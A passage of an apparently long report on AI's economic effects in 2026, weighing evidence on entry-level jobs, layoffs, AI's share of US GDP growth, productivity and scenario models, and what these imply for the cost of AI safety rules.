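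They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over time. If pay rises by 6 percent after ChatGPT's release for both chatbot users and non-users, the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. They found average effects close to zero on both earnings and hours, and the data are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2 percent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people at the same rate as those that didn't.

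In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the technology, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment had fallen in Danish occupations exposed to AI, much as in America. But the fall was no larger at firms that had adopted chatbots, as we would expect it to be if AI were letting employers do without beginners. This is the best evidence that something else explains at least part of the American gap.

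This evidence doesn't settle the question, though. The comparison group included AI users, since about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots on the job even where their employers did nothing to promote them. The comparison would also miss any drop in hiring at firms without AI that lose customers to rivals using it. The records also end in 2024, before companies had today's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

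All three sets of findings could be correct. If AI has led employers to hire fewer beginners but has not affected other workers, the ADP data would show a gap among young workers. The occupational mix would hardly change, because beginners are a small part of the workforce. The average Danish chatbot user, who already has a job, would earn the same as before. But the studies offer different explanations for why fewer beginners are getting jobs, and none can yet show which is right.

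### American employment in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about 178,000 that month. It has shrunk by 1 million in a year.

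A single month's jobs figure is weak evidence. Monthly changes in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March, according to *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026). First estimates are also revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put October's gain at 165,000, but a month later the bureau cut its combined total for September and October by 78,000.

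US employers added an average of 48,000 jobs a month in the year to September, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public*. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that economic growth at the pace of the past two years should have produced about 155,000 a month. He blames the shortfall mainly on tighter immigration policy, which has left employers with fewer people to hire. AI could also explain a shortfall like that. Economists at the Federal Reserve think the labour force may have almost stopped growing. If so, the country needs hardly any new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

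Low unemployment fits Kelly's explanation better than it fits mass automation. But if workers were scarce, employers should be bidding up pay. Hourly wages rose by only 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so weak demand for workers may also be a factor.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued against an AI effect on jobs in July. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises his essay. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, there was about one vacancy for every unemployed person, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was close to its highest in decades. More importantly, unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. SIEPR similarly reports that since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations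 most exposed to AI and 0.85 points in the least exposed.

McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation in the government's database includes tasks that Claude does not handle, so people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. He works for a company that sells AI, which might give him a motive to play down job losses, but his conclusion contradicts his chief executive.

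However, unemployment rates by occupation leave out some people who want work. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one does not count as an unemployed programmer, however many programming jobs she has applied for. People who give up looking are not counted as unemployed at all. McCrory acknowledges that companies have been hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before.

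### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs on company and government payrolls. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports only about 1,200 such layoffs for October. Goldman's analysts see the harm to employment mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

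The count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on what companies choose to announce. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Another may cut staff to pay for AI equipment, in which case AI caused the layoffs without taking over the work. SIEPR reports that industry leaders and economists doubt many of these announcements. Fashion may also influence which reasons companies give. CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Goldman's report, notes that companies now cite AI less often and market and economic conditions more.

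But the count also misses a lot, because it includes only announced layoffs for which the company cites AI. It leaves out firms that don't replace people who leave or that cancel their graduate intake. The ADP study suggests that most of the adjustment happens in these ways, and human resources executives told researchers much the same.

Companies may also be waiting for a downturn before they lay off workers because of AI. Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that employers have historically put off automation layoffs until downturns, as reported in Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. In a recession, a company has to cut costs anyway and may discover that it can manage without the people it dismissed. By November, Goldman thought that the expected wave of AI layoffs had been delayed and that the "low-hire, low-fire" job market would last another year (Lichtenberg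 (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from Goldman's 319,000 extra construction jobs does not give AI's net effect on employment, because the two figures measure different things. The layoff figure is a total of announcements over three and a half years, and many of the people laid off have since found other work. The construction figure compares current employment with a trend. Neither includes people companies would have hired if not for AI.

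### Why the alarmed are not reassured

Tawil describes one side of the debate, "the alarmed", as arguing that AI will be able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar jobs within about a decade. They expect employers to adopt it quickly because it costs less than people and works around the clock. They don't expect new jobs to make up for the losses, because AI threatens many professions at once and may learn the new tasks as quickly as people do.

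The first step looks more plausible every year. Tawil cites an OpenAI test built from professionals' work tasks that took people seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, as equal to or better than a professional's in 83 percent of cases, and newer models are stronger. The second step is less certain. Even if a model is right 99 percent of the time, someone may still have to check everything it produces. Most companies' data and procedures were also not designed for AI. Changing them may be slow, since factories took more than 40 years to reorganise around electricity.

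The third step matters most. In the translation example, the money customers saved paid for jobs elsewhere. People alarmed about AI expect businesses to spend much of the gain on more automation instead, and AI to compete for any new work that appears. If they are right, the usual reason for expecting total employment to recover no longer holds.

McCrory's figures are evidence against the idea that mass displacement has already begun, but they can't refute an argument about what more capable models will do. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The first year has passed without job losses on that scale, though the gap among young workers is in the part of the workforce he warned about.

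### What history does and doesn't show

Optimists reply that people have predicted mass unemployment from machines many times and have been wrong. A prominent example of this argument is *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the funders of the campaign for light rules. It argues that pessimists commit the "lump-of-labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done.

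The essay's best-known example is the spreadsheet. It describes an "explosion of bookkeepers" after spreadsheets arrived, but then states that America lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Cheaper calculation might explain the net gain of half a million jobs, but finance also grew for other reasons, and the essay does not estimate how many analysts there would have been without spreadsheets. The totals also don't show how many bookkeepers became analysts.

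Travel agents are a better example. Their number has halved since 2000, yet the share of Americans with jobs is about the same, after adjusting for an ageing population. The economy evidently absorbed the people who left. Average pay at travel agencies also rose from 87 to 99 percent of the average for all workers, although this may be partly because the worst-paid agents left first.

The long-run record is strong evidence that past technologies did not cause permanent mass unemployment. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the policy institute CEPA, points out that output per hour in several Western European countries rose 18-fold between 1870 and 1998 while employment stayed steady.

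New technology can leave the workers it displaces worse off, even if it creates jobs for others. Tawil cites research showing that telephone operators displaced in the 1930s struggled to find new work and were worse off afterwards. Goldman has found early signs of the same effect today. Workers who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find another, and those aged 35 and over are hit hardest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The ADP study finds that employers have mostly not dismissed experienced workers, but those they do dismiss may suffer badly.

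Williamson's figures also cast doubt on promises of large job gains. As productivity rose 18-fold, people became much richer and worked shorter hours, but the share of people with jobs didn't rise sharply. Over the long run, total employment depends mostly on how many people want to work. A technology can move people into better-paid jobs without greatly increasing the number employed.

### Are large job gains already under way?

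The evidence that using AI creates jobs is thin. In one study that SIEPR cites, firms that bought AI tools for their staff increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years, but this may be because growing firms are more likely to buy new tools. Job advertisements for software developers have recently grown faster than those for other occupations, as the task model predicts if demand for code is elastic. But as far as the payroll data show, young developers have not shared in the recovery.

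Broader surveys find almost no effect in either direction. The a16z essay quotes a Census Bureau paper in which about 5 percent of firms using AI reported a change in staff numbers, with 2.3 percent of firms reporting an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. The essay's claim that AI has so far created more jobs than it has removed is based instead on data-centre construction and the trades that serve it.

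The hundreds of thousands of jobs Huang cites therefore come from building AI, and studies of its use don't support claims of large job gains or losses so far. If a safety rule delayed a new model by several months, few existing jobs would depend on that model's release. The rule might postpone jobs the model would have created, or spare some it would have replaced, and current employment data can't show which number is larger.

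## How much of today's growth comes from AI?

Supporters of light rules also cite economic growth. In May 2026 Sacks wrote that AI had supplied 75 percent of the growth in America's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) in the first quarter. He concluded that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, even a rule that only slowed progress could be very expensive.

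AI can raise GDP through spending and through productivity. When companies build data centres, their purchases from American producers count towards GDP immediately. Productivity gains come later, if people who use AI produce more per hour. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, conclude that AI has so far appeared in the national accounts mainly as spending, because firms need time to reorganise their work around it. Figures like Sacks's 75 percent usually measure this spending.

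### Why economists subtract imported chips

GDP is the sum of consumer spending (*C*), investment (*I*), government spending (*G*) and exports (*X*), minus imports (*M*):

GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + *X* − *M*.

The formula subtracts imports because the other terms include foreign goods, which the country did not produce. If an American company buys a $1 million server from a factory in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $1 million and GDP stays the same. Semafor's *AI-related imports prove to be drag on US growth* (2026) is a slightly misleading headline, because subtracting the imported servers cancels out the part of investment spent on them and does not reduce American production.

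Here is an example with invented numbers. A country's GDP grows from $1,000 billion to $1,020 billion, or 2 percent. Over the same year its AI investment rises from $20 billion to $30 billion, and $6 billion of the extra $10 billion pays for imported hardware.

- Before subtracting imports, AI investment accounts for $10 billion of the $20 billion of growth, or 50 percent.
- After subtracting them, it accounts for $4 billion, or 20 percent.

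Growth also depends on the change in investment, not its level. If the country spends $30 billion again the next year, AI investment adds nothing to growth, although just as many builders have work. If spending drops back to $20 billion and the share of imports stays the same, the drop takes $4 billion off GDP.

In the United States, the import share is high. Nvidia designs its chips there, but Asian companies make most advanced chips, and many servers come from Mexico and Vietnam. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), AI-related products made up 23 percent of all American imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. But subtracting these imports may slightly understate AI's contribution to growth. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the accounts may miss some of the value that companies like Nvidia create at home if official statistics do not fully record it as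 exports of services.

### Apollo's 65 percent and the lower estimates

The most prominent recent estimate comes from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. In *The Daily Spark* on 19 November, Slok (2026) calculated that AI investment had contributed about 1.3 percentage points of the economy's roughly 2 percent growth over the last three quarters. That is 65 percent of the growth, mostly from software and computers. Slok did not subtract imports, and he noted that the net boost was "likely somewhat smaller".

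Six days later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent, which adds about 0.2 points to growth over the three quarters. If Slok's 1.3 points stayed the same, AI's share would fall to about 60 percent. But Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to stronger investment in AI and software, so Slok's figure probably needs to rise too.

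Imports make a much bigger difference. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve Board economists, adds up the growth contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Because households buy some imported computers, it counts only a fraction of these imports, equal to capital goods' share of all imported capital and consumer goods. Axios reports that, by this method, AI investment contributed 0.73 points of the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for imports. That is about 35 percent of growth, compared with 56 percent before the subtraction and the 75 percent that Sacks gave for the same quarter.

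The bank ING gets a similar result. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley first counts all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction as AI, and finds that they account for half of the growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The equipment category includes photocopiers and medical instruments, so he drops most of it, and the share falls to 44 percent. Subtracting net imports of computers and chips reduces the share to 36 percent.

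| Estimate | Period | Share of growth before subtracting imports | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slok | first three quarters of 2026 | 65% | not calculated |
| Soto and colleagues | first quarter of 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Knightley | year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% | 36% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | first three quarters of 2025 | not calculated | about 20% |

Even a third may be too high. The national accounts don't record AI separately, so these estimates include ordinary office computers and software unrelated to language models. Soto and colleagues also don't subtract imported cooling and electrical equipment from their total.

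Goldman Sachs's estimates are far lower. TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* reports that the bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI investment had "basically zero" effect on growth in 2025. In November 2026 the bank put the effect at about 0.1 percentage points, according to the Taiwanese news report *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (方, 2026). Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) also found that AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled each other out in most quarters.

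AI's share of growth also swings widely when growth is weak. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI investment contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and only 0.14 points after. But on the latest figures the economy grew at an annual rate of just 0.2 percent that quarter, so even 0.14 points would be about 70 percent of growth.

### The stock market and interest rates

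Besides driving investment, AI has pushed up share prices, and people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. Goldman estimates that this wealth effect was worth 0.25 percent of GDP over the past year, according to *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Knightley's estimate is larger, at 0.44 percent. He starts from a $33 trillion rise in households' financial assets since ChatGPT's release and assumes households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. That gives about $500 billion over three and a half years, or $144 billion a year. He attributes the entire rise to AI, including gains shares would have made anyway, so Goldman's lower figure seems more believable.

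The boom has also held back other parts of the economy. Hatzius blames AI-linked borrowing, along with large government deficits, for a rise of about one percentage point in long-term interest rates across rich countries. If the rise lasts, he expects it to reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6 percent. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that spending on computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter while investment in housing fell by 3.3 percent, as data centres squeezed out home building. Knightley thinks technology spending also "cannibalised" other business investment, which shrank year on year for six quarters in a row. Adding up AI spending without accounting for these losses will overstate how much AI has raised growth.

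### Why the boost may be near its peak

In October Hatzius wrote that the AI boom's boost to growth would peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Goldman still expects global AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). But the bank expects the yearly increase, as a share of GDP, to be largest in the first half of 2027. Once the increases get smaller, AI investment adds less to growth each year, even if the total keeps rising.

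Productivity would then have to take over as the source of growth, and Slok sees little sign that this is happening. He found that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins are rising at the seven largest technology companies in the S&P 500 share index but flat at the other 493 companies. He concluded that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" outside the technology sector. He added that ordinary companies have begun to treat AI as a cost to control.

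Slok's finding is consistent with his 65 percent figure, since a company's spending on AI counts toward GDP whether or not the spending earns a return. But profit margins are an imperfect test of whether AI is useful. If every accounting firm uses AI to work faster and competition forces them all to cut their fees, their clients get the benefit and the firms' margins stay flat.

Hatzius still expects the investment to raise productivity and profits. He thinks one of the main ways it will do so is by disrupting the labour market, which would hurt the economy in the short run.

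### What the productivity figures show

Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, is a better test than profit margins. It should rise when AI lets people do more with the same equipment, even if customers get the whole benefit. Slok found no lift in this measure either, using a San Francisco Fed version that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

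Soto and colleagues look for AI's effect on output per hour instead. They sort industries into three groups by exposure to AI, with information, finance and professional services at the top and construction, utilities and hospitality at the bottom. Productivity does appear to grow faster in the most exposed industries. But the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady over time, whereas a boost from AI should have widened the gap.

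Controlled studies regularly find that AI speeds up particular tasks, but the national figures don't move, and this may be because the gain across the whole economy is still small. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill a fifth of a worker's week, she saves 10 percent of her hours. If one worker in ten uses AI this way, the whole economy saves 1 percent of its hours. Spread over three years, that raises productivity growth by about a third of a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss among the normal ups and downs. The gain could be smaller still, because a programmer who writes code faster may have to wait for someone else to test it.

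Official statistics may also miss real gains. In many services, statisticians infer output from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to draft the same contracts in half the time and halves its prices, its productivity doubles. But if statisticians don't notice the price cut, they will record half the output from half the hours, and no change in productivity.

Soto and colleagues say the economy is in a "buildout phase" and note that productivity gains from earlier major technologies arrived years after the investment. In February, Slok was less sure that AI's benefits would appear after a delay, saying "Maybe not" (Ma 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the data*). A delay would explain the current figures, but so would a technology that never has much effect outside a few industries.

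Finished data centres could add to GDP sooner than this by selling AI services. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $200,000 a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. It would pay for itself within about a year if customers rented it all the time at those prices. On that basis, they think AI services could soon add as much to GDP as the investment has.

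How much AI sales add to GDP depends on who the customers are. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription counts towards GDP directly. When a carmaker buys the same service, the subscription is a cost of making cars, like steel, and GDP rises only if the carmaker produces more value as a result. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that most sales go to final users, but acknowledge that nobody has data on the split. If mainstream companies are now cutting back, as Slok reports, full use at high prices also looks less certain than it did in January.

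### Benefits that GDP misses

GDP records what people pay, so it leaves out most of the value of a free chatbot. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans used generative AI in August 2025. Knightley cites bank records suggesting that only 2 to 3 percent of households pay for it, typically $20 to $30 a month, so most users evidently pay nothing.

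Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Spending data can't measure it, so these figures are only illustrative. If 150 million Americans use free chatbots and would each pay $10 a month rather than lose them, the surplus is $18 billion a year, or roughly 0.05 percent of GDP. If they would each pay $100, it is $180 billion, or about 0.5 percent, in the same range as the investment boost.

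People would keep most of this benefit under a frontier safety rule, because they could still use the models already on the market. If the rule delayed the next model, they would lose only the value it adds over the current one.

### What would happen if AI investment fell?

The consultancy Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall in 2028. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates that a pullback would cut American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, as reported in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the equipment, would probably suffer more. His colleague Stephen Brown argues that there would be no recession if demand for AI services held up. Data centres take so long to build that developers would finish those already started, and technology companies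 have hired few people they might then lay off.

A fall in share prices could do more damage than the fall in investment. Econbrowser calculated in August that GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth merely stopped growing. Combined with Shearing's 0.3 points, that would lower growth by about one point, enough to turn 2 percent growth into 1 percent. Brown also names falling share prices as a risk.

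The dot-com boom is a worrying precedent for AI investment. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Slok (2026) notes that US investment in telecoms and fibre networks peaked at 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000, then collapsed and tipped the country into a mild recession. Analysts expect the largest cloud companies alone to spend about 3 percent of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. However, Shearing points out that American factories made more of the equipment in the dot-com boom than they do now, so they lost more when it ended.

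The writer Matthew Yglesias (2026) objects to subtracting AI from growth. A reader asked him whether an international agreement to slow AI would burst the bubble and wreck the economy. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, he replied that this kind of reasoning changes one part of the economy and holds the rest fixed, whereas the resources that now go into AI "would not otherwise sit idle".

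The recent data partly support him. If AI companies borrowed less, interest rates might fall, and more people could afford to build houses. Unemployment is only 4 percent, so other employers would probably want many of the electricians. The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates to encourage other spending.

But the adjustment would take time, as it did after 2000, when many resources sat idle for a while. An electrician can move fairly easily from a data centre to a housing project, but a half-finished data centre is of little use for anything else. The Federal Reserve might also hesitate to cut interest rates, because prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October. And if falling share prices made households spend less, builders would have fewer buyers just when workers became available.

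Yglesias's point is also about current output. If workers build houses instead of data centres, GDP may be about the same this year, but the country will have more homes and less computing power afterwards. Whether that is a loss depends on how productive the computing would have been.

### What a share of growth says about safety rules

AI's share of current growth roughly indicates how much the economy depends on rising AI investment in the short run. If AI contributes 0.7 percentage points of 2.1 percent growth, as in the first quarter, and investment then stays level, growth falls to 1.4 percent until other spending fills the gap. A fall in investment or share prices would reduce growth further. But Sacks's comparison with halting the economy doesn't follow even from his own figure of 75 percent, because the other quarter of growth would continue and the economy would keep producing what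 it already produces.

AI's share of growth doesn't show how much a particular rule would reduce investment. If a rule cut AI's contribution by a tenth, growth would fall by 0.07 percentage points, before counting any other spending that replaced the lost investment. As with construction jobs, the loss from disclosure rules would probably be much smaller, and the loss from pacing could be much larger.

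Slok's work also weakens the argument that every delay does serious economic harm. Lichtenberg reports that Slok thinks ordinary companies can manage without the newest model and won't pay for it. If he is right, a delay of a few months in the next model would at first do most companies little harm. Technology firms and start-ups, which are spending more on AI, would lose more.

Safety rules could still cost the economy a lot, even if AI's share of growth is small today. Most of the benefit that investors hope for is future productivity, which current GDP does not include. If AI is about to make workers much more productive, delaying it by a year could reduce growth by far more than the 0.1 to 0.7 points that investment now contributes.

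## Could AI bring much faster growth, and would workers share it?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth vary widely. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Amodei has said that AI could push GDP growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, according to *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). The American economy normally grows by about 2 percent a year.

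*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers this whole range with one model of the American economy up to 2030. Anthropic's research institute published the paper, and Peter McCrory, the Anthropic economist who saw no AI effect on unemployment in July, is one of its authors. The paper describes three scenarios, attaches no probabilities to them, and says that nobody can yet rule any of them out.

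### What goes into the scenarios

The model divides all work into tasks and all workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, 62 percent of the total, have jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices. In the model, AI directly affects only their tasks, not those of other workers such as electricians and cooks. The split is crude, since the cognitive group includes teachers and doctors, who also do plenty of physical work.

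The scenarios differ mainly in these assumptions about 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI when it could do the task | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
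| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

The last row means that in the modest scenario, a laid-off office worker who looks for work as an electrician is 17 percent as successful as someone already in that group. Korinek and colleagues derived that figure from records of how often unemployed people change occupation. They lowered it in the other scenarios because switching is harder when many people try at once.

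Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that people or firms do with AI, which is 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The paper estimates the share at about 1.4 percent in mid-2026, based on records of how people use Claude and a Census Bureau survey of firms. The share would have to grow 21-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario.

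### From tasks to GDP

To find the gain in total factor productivity, the model multiplies four numbers: labour's share of the economy (0.6), the share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use it, and the gain per use, expressed as a natural logarithm. In the substantial scenario this gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. The same sum for the extreme scenario gives 0.144. Exact solutions are slightly lower, at 3.1 and 13.4 percent.

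GDP rises by much more than this because AI makes capital more profitable, so investors pay for more computers, machines and buildings. In the substantial scenario the country has 14 percent more capital in 2030 than it would have had without AI, and in the extreme scenario 56 percent more. The results for 2030 are:

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
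| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

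The three paths barely differ until the end of 2027, so no one can tell from the employment and growth figures of late 2026 which one the economy is on.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable AI will become, how much people will use it and how long displaced workers will take to find jobs. When they fed the answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for the model, and public expectations are weak evidence about what will happen.

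### The fastest growth comes with the worst job market

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers instead of owners of capital. It falls in the model because the whole wage for an automated task becomes income for the owner of the machine, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. But as automated work gets cheaper, customers spend a larger part of their money on work that still needs people, which tends to raise the labour share. Economists call this the Baumol effect. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) analyses a different model in which automation also spreads over time, and there too the shift of income to machine owners outweighs the Baumol effect, so capital's share rises.

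In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher than it would have been without AI, and workers as a group get almost none of the increase. The average wage rises by 9.7 percent, but the share of the labour force with a job falls from 96.2 to 88.1 percent. Total pay therefore rises by only 0.5 percent, while capital income rises by 81 percent.

Workers outside the cognitive group do very well, because the economy needs more of the work AI can't do and few people can quickly switch to it. Cognitive workers lose about 31 percent of their combined pay. The government could make up that loss with transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. But no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. They would cost roughly as much as the main American programmes for retired people, Social Security and Medicare,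 combined.

Jobs and growth are therefore separate outcomes, and AI could deliver one without the other. Suppose a safety rule moved the United States from the extreme scenario to the substantial one. By the figures in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, GDP in 2030 would be $36.3 trillion instead of $44.4 trillion, a loss of $8.1 trillion. But unemployment would be 4.6 percent instead of 11.9 percent, and workers' total pay would be slightly higher. So an opponent could correctly say that the rule would reduce growth, but not that it would reduce employment, at least in 2030.

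A serious weakness of this comparison is that the extreme scenario has more displacement partly by assumption. Besides more capable AI, it assumes a higher share of automation, no new tasks and the least effective job searches. A rule that only slowed AI down would not necessarily change the last three. It might just postpone the same disruption, although workers would have longer to retrain.

Slower growth doesn't always protect workers either. In another run of the model, AI is only as capable as in the substantial scenario but as disruptive as in the extreme one, and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but total labour income falls. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain.

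The supply of capital has a large effect on wages. In the extreme scenario, if investors can easily add as much capital as the economy needs, the average wage is 30 percent higher than without AI. If capital is hard to add, its owners can charge more for it, and the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI. Much of this capital would be chips and data centres, so if the model is right, local bans on data centres could reduce workers' share of the gains as well as cut construction jobs.

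The 11.9 percent unemployment rate depends on how quickly employers cut the pay of cognitive workers, which is also uncertain. If pay adjusts immediately, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, but their wages are 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay adjusts very slowly, their unemployment rate reaches 24 percent and their wages hold up. The model is more informative about the size of the loss than about how much of it comes through unemployment and how much through lower pay.

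The model also leaves out robots, recessions, financial crises, policy responses and catastrophes. It doesn't account for people who lose their jobs spending less and causing further job losses, which could make the disruption worse. Some economists who reviewed the work for Anthropic doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment. Others complained that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up research.

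### Why the hardest tasks limit output

The history of computing gives one reason to doubt the extreme scenario. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Anthropic paper. Jones points out that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year throughout that period.

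Jones and Tonetti explain this with "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. Let *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on be the amounts of each task that an economy completes. Its total output is

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes, and even an infinite amount of one can't make up for a lack of another.

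In an economy with only two tasks, designing houses and building them, the formula simplifies to *Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂) when σ is 0.5, the value in the Anthropic model. If the economy does 100 units of each task, output is 1 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 50.

- AI doubles design to 200 units. Output rises to about 67.
- AI raises design tenfold to 1,000 units. Output rises to about 91.
- AI makes design unlimited. Output reaches 100 and stops.

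Infinitely good design software therefore only doubles output, because people still have to build the houses. Output can rise further if the designers become builders. Suppose half the workforce used to design and all of them retrain. Building capacity then doubles, which raises the limit on output from 100 to 200 units. In this example, two thirds of the possible gain (100 of the 150 extra units) depends on people changing occupation, which is slow and unpleasant for them.

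Using American data, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. On this account, most growth has come from shifting tasks to fast-improving machines, and AI would continue this.

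They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the whole private economy's past pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. The explosion happens only when machines take over the last weak links.

These dates deserve little trust, though the general argument is more reliable. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and describe one of their measurements as "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses an earlier version of their paper in which an explosion might become detectable after 2100.

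### The case against double-digit growth

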